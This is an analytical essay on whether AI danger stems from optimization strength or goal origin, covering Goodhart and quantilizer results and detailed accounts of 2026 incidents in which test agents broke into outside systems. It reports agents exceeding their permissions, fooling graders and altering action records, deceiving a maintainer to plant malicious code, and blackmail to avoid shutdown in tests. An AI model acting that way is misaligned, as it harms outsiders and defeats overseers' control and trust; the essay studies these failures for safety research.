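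Aouad and colleagues explain the formula by comparing optimization to picking the largest of many random draws from a bell curve. The largest of 1,000 draws is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the largest of a million is only about 4.9 above. Developers who have compared few answers can identify only the best of those few, and searching harder can't supply the missing information. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles the useful amount of optimization but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

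This result limits how much optimization can improve the outcome. It does not by itself predict that further optimization will make the outcome worse, though Aouad and colleagues warn that optimizing beyond what the data support risks this. The result also means that no level of optimization strength is excessive for every goal, since the same search could be helpful with a well-informed proxy and wasteful or harmful with a poor one.

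### Sudden drops

The curves in these experiments bend gradually, so a developer who could see the true reward would know when to stop. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found cases where the true reward fell abruptly. They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed goals in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, the treatment of diabetes and a video game. They made the agents more powerful by enlarging their neural networks, and in some tests by giving them more training, finer control or better information.

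In one traffic test, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. The agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. Small networks learned to merge, slightly slowing the cars behind. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there. To see why this scores well, suppose ten cars on the highway travel at 100 km/h if nobody merges, and all eleven travel at 85 km/h if the car joins them. Parking the car gives a higher average speed, 1,000/11 or about 91 km/h, even though that car never arrives.

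For five of the nine goals, the true reward fell as agents became more powerful, and for four of those five it fell suddenly. A trick like parking the car is all-or-nothing, so behaviour can change abruptly when a network becomes able to learn it. Looking at slightly weaker agents would have given little warning.

The other four goals caused no such fall. In the video game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. More capable agents flew further and passed more checkpoints, so their scores generally rose too. Some of the harm is also debatable. In the epidemic test, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both serious illness and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the goal left out the political damage early restrictions would cause. They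 chose the flaws themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real goals fail, but the results do show that agents can pursue a flawed goal much harder without the true reward falling.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a more general reason to expect surprises: different kinds of failure tend to appear at different strengths of optimization. Weak optimization mostly selects for random errors in the proxy. Stronger optimization can break the connection between the proxy and the real aim, and then reach unusual situations where the proxy no longer tracks that aim. At the highest strengths, other agents, or agents that the optimization itself produced, may manipulate the proxy, and they would have a reason to wait until testing was over.

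*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. Gao and colleagues did make a successful forecast, but they needed a measure of the true reward, and developers use a proxy because they don't have one. The sudden drops also show how a forecast from weaker systems could fail. The same uncertainty weakens the argument for a limit, because nobody would know where to set it. It could be so low that it rules out a great deal of useful and harmless optimization, or so high that the breaking point comes first.

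### Why rare errors can decide the outcome

Whether stronger selection helps or hurts can depend on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats an answer's score as its true quality plus an error. The error distribution has a light tail if the probability of an error falls quickly as its size grows, as on a bell curve, and a heavy tail if it falls slowly.

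Suppose that a proxy scores each answer by its quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer's expected quality is then half its score, so an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 10 has an expected quality of 5. Selecting harder for high scores keeps improving the answers on average, even though the proxy is no more accurate.

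If quality follows the same curve but the chance of an error above *x* is 1/x², one answer in 100 has an error above 10, while fewer than one in a billion trillion has a quality above 10. A score of 10 is therefore almost entirely error, with an expected quality of only about 0.3. At a score of 1,000, the expected quality is practically zero. A strong optimizer selects almost entirely for error, and the answers it picks are of ordinary quality.

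Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. By Marklund and colleagues' definition, it isn't a catastrophe, because quality only returns to what it was before optimization. The result gets worse than that only if the errors that raise the score also do damage. Parking the car, for example, raises the score but strands the passengers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender also does damage, because it raises its score by sacrificing things that people value.

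The results for light tails assume that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably false in practice. The earlier experiments support this view. Gao and colleagues point out that independent bell-curve errors would make the true reward rise forever, so the fall they measured must have some other cause.

Heavy tails also undermine the common precaution of penalizing a model for moving far, in KL divergence, from its original behaviour. Suppose the proxy mistakenly gives a score of a million to one in a trillion of the original model's answers. A model that gives such an answer once in 100,000 replies raises its average score by 10, yet its KL divergence from the original is less than 0.0002. The penalty would barely increase, and the other 99,999 replies would be no better than before.

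Kwa and colleagues checked two open-source reward models for heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves, and a deliberate search for high-scoring nonsense found only small gains. This is mildly reassuring about those reward models, though Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may differ. Developers can also prevent this particular failure by capping the score.

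A small error in a goal can matter just as much if the system can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses goals that give slight credit for something useful only as a step toward the real aim. Suppose finishing a project is worth 100 points and takes 1,000 steps, so an agent that keeps finishing projects earns 0.1 points per step. If the goal also mistakenly gives 5 points, a twentieth of the reward for finishing, for every step spent holding the necessary tools, the agent scores far more by holding them forever, and optimizing the goal leads it to finish nothing. The sketch in which harm equals the error in a goal multiplied by the strength of pursuit therefore needs care, because an error that looks small can have a large effect once an agent plans around it.

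### Whether enough ability makes any fixed goal catastrophic

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closest to proving that optimization strength, rather than goal origin, determines AI danger. It considers a system that knows its environment perfectly and pursues a goal that depends only on outcomes, not on how the system brings them about. Under the paper's conditions, the system causes a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an enormous amount of information about what people want.

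Weak systems are safe in this model because causing a disaster takes skill. An untrained robot would fall over, and a coding agent that acted at random on an energy grid's software would struggle to get a single change accepted. But a superintelligent agent with the goal of reducing outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that tests its code. The number of outages would fall while the risk of a huge blackout rose. Designers could rule out this trick once they had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list.

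In the simplest version of the model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let *s* be the share of outcomes that are safe, *a* the chance that any given outcome turns out to be achievable, and *v* how often the system must end up with a safe one. The goal must then contain at least this many bits of information about people's preferences:

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

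The part in square brackets is roughly what it takes to specify one safe outcome. The factor 1/a appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be achievable and so has to list many alternatives.

The formula gives about 4 million bits under the invented assumptions that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, an outcome has a one in a million chance of being achievable, and the result must be safe only half the time. That is half a megabyte, less than many photographs. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. The conclusion depends on these quantities, which nobody has measured.

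It also depends on how far people's judgments generalize. The main theorem assumes that what people think of one outcome reveals nothing about what they think of any other. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Language models appear to generalize human preferences more widely than either version allows, which is why they can follow instructions that nobody wrote examples for. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that companies usually stop training a model before deploying it, and that such a model isn't explicitly optimizing an outcome-based goal, though it may behave as if it were. Their theorem therefore gives precise conditions under which the strength view would be true, but leaves open whether real systems meet them.

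### Limiting how hard a system optimizes

The same work contains a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. As long as some harmless actions are better than others, then however little information a designer can convey, some goal pursued with a moderate level of optimization does better than an uninformed system. The proof shows that such a level exists but gives no way to find it.

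In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit optimization using what Taylor calls quantilizers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, explains the idea in its 2015 announcement, *New paper*. A maximizer takes whichever action it expects to score best. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people would ordinarily take, and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of them. *Embedded Agency* compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely safe, whereas an optimizer with a flawed goal might seek out the rotten one.

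No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. This limits the harm, provided that actions can have costs but no negative ones:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

Suppose one in a million of the trades people ordinarily make would crash the market and cost $1 billion. The average cost is then $1,000 per trade. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of these trades has an expected cost of at most $100,000 per trade, even if its goal gives no weight to crashes. A maximizer would make the disastrous trade every time if that trade scored best, at a cost of $1 billion each time.

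Each extra bit of optimization halves *q* and so doubles the upper limit on expected harm. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, with *n* in place of 1/*q*, because the proxy can select a bad answer only if the model happens to write it. These limits are the clearest mathematical support for the view that danger grows with optimization strength. They hold for any flaw in the goal, wherever the goal came from, but they don't predict how much harm will occur below the limit.

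A quantilizer is only as safe as its trusted distribution. If one in ten ordinary trades were harmful, the top 10% could all be harmful. Protection that looks strong for one decision also amounts to very little over a long task, because a system that picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 billion times as likely as people would.

Practical tests have had mixed results. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compared quantilizers with maximizers and with systems that imitated human players in three simulated games. The maximizers exploited the flawed goals in all three and did worse than the quantilizers. But quantilizers clearly beat imitation in only one game, where the task was to make a one-legged robot hop. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game,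 the only one where Taylor's guarantee applied.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weakening optimization would probably not be a worthwhile safeguard, because it would limit a system's planning on harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. It also discusses limiting how far ahead a system learns to plan, which would leave its performance over shorter periods intact. This limit narrows the goal's scope more than it weakens optimization, and is closer to Drexler's proposal for bounded tasks. The objection to weaker optimization is reasonable for everyday work but less persuasive for rare decisions with very large stakes, where the added safety could justify some loss of performance.

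### Whether abler models pursue goals more steadily

All of these results assume that a stronger system pursues its goal consistently. Real models also make mistakes that serve no goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same tasks and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging a model's answers, and variance is how much those answers differ. If the right answer is 0, a model that always answers 3 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half is right on average, so all its error is variance. The first model behaves as though it were aiming at the wrong target, and the second as though it had no steady aim. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance.

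Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But when they compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were still more incoherent, with little difference in accuracy.

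Larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as incoherent as smaller models' errors, or more so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate test, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

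A larger model can be more incoherent than a smaller one and still be better at reaching the target, because incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 2 to 1, total error falls from 10 to 2, while incoherence rises from 20% to 50%.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, capability is a poor measure of optimization strength, because a very capable system could waste much of its ability on inconsistent actions. It could still be dangerous, since an erratic system with access to a power grid can cause a blackout without aiming to. But neither optimization strength nor the origin of the system's goals would explain that danger well.

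Incoherence is not a reliable protection, partly because developers can reduce it. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Averaging is harder for an agent in the real world, which often can't undo an action and try again, but other ways of checking and correcting errors might help.

The other reason is that these tasks had clear right answers, so the goal was hardly ever wrong. Hägele and colleagues expect greater capability to reduce variance and failures of inner alignment, but not failures of outer alignment, where the objective is wrong. They worry that the objective's flaws would eventually account for most of the error in those cases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had a badly specified objective, and they were coherent enough to get through several layers of security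 while pursuing it.

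## What the 2026 agent incidents show about assigned goals

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute reported that AI agents had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. People had assigned every task, but nobody had asked the agents to attack outsiders. The incidents show what capable agents can do with assigned goals, though it is less clear that the agents were still pursuing those goals when they did the damage.

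OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face break-ins in July, saying its models had gone to extreme lengths for a "rather narrow testing goal". It reported on its full investigation in August. Also in August, AISI's *Incident Report* described a case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed four incidents in September.

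| | OpenAI's tests | AISI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Use a named flaw in test software to retrieve a hidden answer | Retrieve protected data from a simulated network | Retrieve a hidden answer from a target machine |
| Harm | Agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems | Agents tried to deceive real people and plant malicious code, without success | Agents broke into outside systems, took private data and deleted some records |
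| Stated cause | Cheating, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and goals adopted from other agents | Persistence on a hard task | Recklessness and biased reasoning in pursuit of the task |

The Hugging Face break-ins did the most damage. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

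AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five took none. In the worst case, Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

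Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs and four models. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, and it then entered a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. It copied the company's user data and deleted some. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 each broke into a system unrelated to their exercises. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of other runs and found nothing as severe.

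AISI concluded that the agent had acted "to complete the task it had been set". Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task. But such explanations can change. In July, Anthropic had said that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. After a closer study, Anthropic decided it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed.

### Tasks with no honest way to finish

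OpenAI's benchmark, ExploitGym, contained 898 tasks, and none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the improvised message board they used to coordinate. Task for task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the rest:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Many of the benchmark's tasks probably had no legitimate solution. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside researchers who investigated the incident at OpenAI, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the benchmark's creators think 30–40% of its programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Yet OpenAI's models solved all but 22% at least once, perhaps because OpenAI's grader checked only the final answer and so credited answers that agents had reached by other means.

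Faulty tasks also contributed to other incidents. AISI had set up some of its runs incorrectly, so the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. These errors can't fully explain the misbehavior, because the agent also misbehaved in some other runs where it had the instructions it needed. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the target machine shut down automatically partway through the exercise, and the internal research model looked for another target.

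The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task. The command to end it failed because of an error in Anthropic's setup. The model tried to give up seven more times before the run ended, and in the meantime broke into someone else's machine. A paperclip maximizer would not try to abandon its goal, so this case fits the classic argument poorly. The harm occurred partly because the model could not end its assigned task.

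Anthropic tested this by replaying the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four steps every time when the replay started at the point where it discovered that its target was gone. When the replay started later, with the model already debating whether the internet it had reached was real, the model gave up within ten steps only 40% of the time.

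Such an exit might help by making forbidden methods less worthwhile. Suppose an agent maximizes only its expected score, and that a pass earns 1 and stopping earns 0. Any forbidden method with a chance of passing is then better than stopping. If stopping honestly on a broken task earned 0.2, methods with less than a one in five chance of working would no longer be worth trying. OpenAI now trains its models with rewards of this kind. But a more capable agent finds methods with better odds, so the same reward for stopping would restrain it less.

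OpenAI's agents had already started breaking limits while pursuing more ordinary goals than those in the hacking exercises, where the models' job was to attack something. In May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on files it could not reach, and it tried and failed to get around the block. Four days later, an agent in another training run was missing a different file and left a note asking whether any other agent had it. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks in training, and completing a spreadsheet is about as harmless a goal as producing bottles in a factory.

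### Harm that the models could foresee

The agents might have done less harm if they had understood that their targets were real. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could tell by showing other copies of the model, one at a time, the responses it had received from outside systems during its incident. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said it was dealing with a real system in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

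Researchers replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added more signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time with or without the added signs.

In October, AISI (2026) published a further study of its own incident. The accompanying technical paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), describes simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where its answer to a direct question was that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall when the researchers edited the summary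 of past events that the model was working from to describe the target as a real person with no connection to the test.

This appears to conflict with one of Anthropic's results from September. When Mythos 5 was told in a single unambiguous line that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, it never published its malicious software by the route it had planned, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The position of a warning may explain part of the difference. When Anthropic reminded the model which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three steps since.

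Yudkowsky's point that a machine can understand human values without acting on them describes Mythos 5 fairly well but Opus 4.7 less well. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. In replays, further proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the target's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the person running the test cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 was reckless in not checking, but it did give weight to permission once the question came up.

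### Goals that agents took from one another

Each of Anthropic's incidents involved one copy of a model working alone, so they show little about how goals spread through a group. OpenAI had also meant its agents to work separately, but according to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

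In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent paused after reasoning that its instructions covered the test software and not a real company's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although no person had authorised anything. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and could trace the assignments of nine back to a single coordinating agent.

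Agents could also restrain one another through messages. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and invited the others to object. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped it. Only a few agents refused to join the attack, and no agent tried to alert a human.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One agent with much of its budget left hesitated because ending its run early would forfeit its own task. It agreed after deciding that its chance of passing was probably near zero anyway, so by its own estimate it was giving up little.

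A subgoal has the same origin as the goal it serves, but it is hard to describe an agent ruining its own run as a step toward completing its own task. These agents were serving an aim that no person had assigned to them, though they didn't necessarily invent it. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool when several share a task, and believes this habit spread to agents with separate tasks. If OpenAI is right, training made the agents willing to help, and other agents supplied the particular jobs.

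AISI saw a milder version of this. One agent left public offers of help for others working on the same exercise, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. Here the cooperation still served the task AISI had set.

### Whether passing the grader was an assigned goal

The instructions for ExploitGym told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that using any other method would count as failure. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They could have submitted those answers and stopped if the goal had been only to obtain them. If the goal had been to use the specified flaw, an agent with an impossible task could only have reported that it was impossible.

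Many of them did neither, because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any improperly obtained answer. They spent days looking for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. The researchers did not check these labels in detail, but the labels suggest that OpenAI's early description of a hunt for solutions was incomplete.

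The agents were trying to satisfy a grader they had read about in the benchmark's published description. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader. It checked only whether the answer was correct, so the agents gained nothing by continuing.

This was arguably an assigned goal. Anyone who sets a test and warns that certain methods will fail tells the test-taker that passing matters. The agents would not have attacked Hugging Face without the assignment, and they mostly chose their methods to suit it. On this view, OpenAI assigned a proxy and the agents pursued it.

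The case for a trained-in goal seems stronger. OpenAI found that complex cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, and that the training had rewarded some of it. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. Another had to give a social media post an exact time through an interface that had no such setting. It gained extra control over the system, changed the time and was also rewarded. This kind of training reinforces any behaviour that earns a reward, including behaviour the instructions forbid.

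Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that such training produces goals at several levels. A model may acquire the goal of succeeding at the task in front of it, but also goals of doing the kinds of things that brought success before and gaining generally useful abilities. This would explain why 66 of the 100 agents showed a broad interest in credentials and shared infrastructure. The game-playing agent behaved similarly when it kept collecting keys after it had more than it could use.

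Anthropic has the most direct evidence that training matters here. It built a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack, with easy technical steps so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. Eight of its ordinary models, including Claude Opus 4.8, never carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in ways that encouraged reward hacking carried it out in 38% of runs. The assigned task was the same and the models had similar abilities, but their training differed. This makes it more plausible that the same thing happened in OpenAI's model, but doesn't prove it.

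The assignment and the training probably each supplied part of the goal. OpenAI's instructions determined which answer an agent was looking for, while training had taught it to treat a pass as success. In the AISI and Anthropic cases, the goal was closer to purely assigned, but the instructions had gaps. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. Anthropic's prompts did not list which systems were in scope. Even in these cases, a model with better training would have filled the gaps differently.

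### How far strength explains the misconduct

OpenAI's results on reasoning effort are the best support for the strength view. The company gave its agents different limits on how much they could reason, some far above what its products allow. The more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to join the message board, and the runs with the most effort drove the incident. This comes close to increasing optimization strength while holding the model and the kind of task constant. Longer runs also gave agents more time to come across the board, so exposure may explain part of the effect.

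Strength also affected how much damage a willing agent could do, since the break-ins depended on finding security flaws that nobody had known about.

Comparisons between models support the opposite conclusion. After its incidents, Anthropic ran eight models through simulated tests. One was a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Others were ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment.

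| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to cross the boundary in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of these models, but its rate of severe harm was well under half that of Mythos 5, and it never tried to cross the boundary in the ordinary tasks. Capability alone therefore does not predict the misconduct in either column. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the runs from AISI's test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point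 in the original run, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

Anthropic thinks it knows part of the reason. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks with a real obstacle, where only accepting failure was rewarded. The company chose the other version, which its employees found much more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers resumed the model's training from a midpoint, with more practice on tasks where it had to accept failure. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the new version had a median score of 2, against 4 for the released model.

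The danger depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how much damage it does each time, and a more capable model may do more damage. The rate of misbehavior fell from 82% to 33%, a factor of about 2.5. If a harmful run by Mythos 5.1 did 2.5 times as much damage on average, the expected harm would be about the same as before.

The simulation results may also be misleading. The newer models did severe harm only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A model that suspects a test may do damage because it believes the damage isn't real, or behave well because it believes it is being watched. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised that they were being tested.

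OpenAI measured how often the same model compromised outside systems during ExploitGym, first with the bare setup OpenAI uses for research and then with the standing instructions and surrounding software that customers get. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100. The instructions and software changed together, so the experiments don't show how much of the drop came from a clearer goal and how much from tighter control. Either way, it is hard to predict how much harm a model will do from its ability without also knowing its instructions and setting.

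A low average rate may offer less protection when many agents can communicate. On July 11, about a fifth of the agents active on the message board were involved with Hugging Face. After one of them found a way into its data, the share rose to more than 90%. Even if production safeguards had left only a handful of willing agents among tens of thousands, one discovery might still have drawn in others, though the safeguards would presumably have made that harder.

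Some harms would take very little ability. A small model with internet access could send the police a false tip about an unsolved murder just by filling in a web form, and a believable tip that named an innocent person could do real damage.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Sherman (2026) wrote in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that OpenAI's models had gone rogue. Fortune (2026) described "a multistep plot of its own creation". Critics such as Khlaaf object that this language excuses the company. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* says more carefully that the agent pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended.

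The word fits if it means only that a system acted outside its permissions. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and found no case where an agent concluded that the attack was part of the task.

"Rogue" can also mean that a system resists human control, and the evidence for that is weaker. ndurner argues in *The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't* that the models stayed corrigible, meaning people could still correct or stop them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks but showed only rare and weak signs of wanting to hide from people. At least a fifth of the agents they studied were interested in altering the records of their own actions, and in the cases the researchers saw, the aim was to fool the scorer. That is only partly reassuring, because people would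 depend on the same records to find out what an agent had done. ndurner also concedes that a less corrigible successor could hide behind this kind of cheating.

In a third sense, a rogue system is one that has acquired its own goals. LeCun said the agents did exactly what people had asked, but that is hard to reconcile with instructions that ruled out other methods. Bengio said they coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, which fits the agents that gave up their own tasks for the group but fits Anthropic's single-agent incidents much less well. Even in OpenAI's case, training and the influence of other agents can explain most of what happened without a machine inventing its own goal.

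ndurner adds that customers pay for the same persistence. In the week of the Hugging Face reports, Anthropic launched Opus 5 and praised it for a similar kind of resourcefulness. The company had given the model a drawing of a machine part and deliberately left it no way to view the picture, so the model wrote its own software to extract the shape from the raw data. Nobody called that rogue, because the workaround harmed no one and broke no rule.

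## Experiments that change where the goal comes from

The agent incidents of 2026 can't show how much a goal's origin matters, because the instructions, the training and the models' abilities all differed between cases. A clean test would vary only the goal's origin, but published experiments usually also change something else, such as what the goal is or whether the model has one.

### Why origin and strength are hard to separate

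Comparing existing systems would be misleading, because the ones most likely to have goals of their own also tend to be the most capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The more capable models chose more consistently, as if ranking the outcomes on a single scale. A model whose choices keep contradicting each other has no stable goal, so weak systems with harmful goals of their own are hard to find.

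Suppose that strong systems do harm in 40% of trials and weak ones in 5%, wherever their goals came from. Suppose also that four in five systems with trained-in goals are strong, but only one in five systems with assigned goals is. The average rates of harm would be:

trained-in goals: (0.8 × 40%) + (0.2 × 5%) = 33%

assigned goals: (0.2 × 40%) + (0.8 × 5%) = 12%

Trained-in goals would look nearly three times as dangerous, although origin has no effect at all in this example.

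Training a new goal into a copy of a model doesn't fully solve the problem, because training can change the model's abilities too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured how eight models changed after further training on narrow sets of examples, and all eight became less coherent. It warns that a loss of capability can make a model score worse on tests of misconduct even if its disposition hasn't changed, because a confused answer about mixing medicines, for instance, may look malicious.

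Changing only the prompt avoids this, since the model stays the same. But a new instruction normally changes the goal itself as well as its origin. Prompt experiments are therefore better for testing whether strength alone predicts danger than whether origin matters once the goal is known.

### Adding a goal to the prompt

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being shut down. In one version, the model had the goal of serving American interests and learned that an employee named Kyle was about to wipe it and was having an affair. Some models reasoned that they couldn't serve American interests after being wiped, and threatened to reveal the affair. Russell's coffee robot disables its off switch for much the same reason, so that it can still fetch the coffee.

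The scenario was deliberately dramatic. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. The behaviour was still real, but a single scenario can't show which of its features caused the blackmail.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 400 scenarios. Each scenario gave the model tools, files and a short, harmless task that it could finish honestly. To separate the effects of goals and threats, the researchers could add a long-term goal, a threat such as the model losing its contract, or both. They counted a run as scheming if the model covertly pursued a misaligned goal.

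| What the prompt added to the task | Runs with scheming |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22–32%, depending on the model |
| A threat | 2 to 8.5 percentage points more |
| A long-term goal | 74–81% in four of the models |
| A long-term goal and a threat | Little further increase |

The model and its tools stayed the same, so the prompt alone caused a large difference in misconduct. This counts against the simplest version of the redundancy reading, which holds that a goal's origin adds no information about danger once strength is known. Knowing whether someone had assigned a long-term goal added a lot of information. The result doesn't count against the more careful version, which assumes that the goal is also known, because the goal changed along with its origin.

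The long-term goals were themselves about gaining power, which makes the percentages less surprising. One goal, given to a security auditor, was to establish persistent access to a bank's systems and become hard to remove. A model that did so was following instructions. The experiment shows that these models will often obey a bad goal in secret, but supporting the paperclip argument would require showing that a harmless goal leads to bad behaviour. Ruan and colleagues also kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed when given a goal and a hint, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models scheme in ordinary use.

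The scoring is another weakness. A language model decided which runs counted as scheming, and Ruan and colleagues compared some of its decisions with human ones. The model flagged every case of scheming, 83% of its flags were correct, and it classified 83% of all the runs correctly. Both figures can be 83% only if the model also flagged every run without scheming in the comparison. Some of the scheming reported in runs without a long-term goal may therefore be false alarms.

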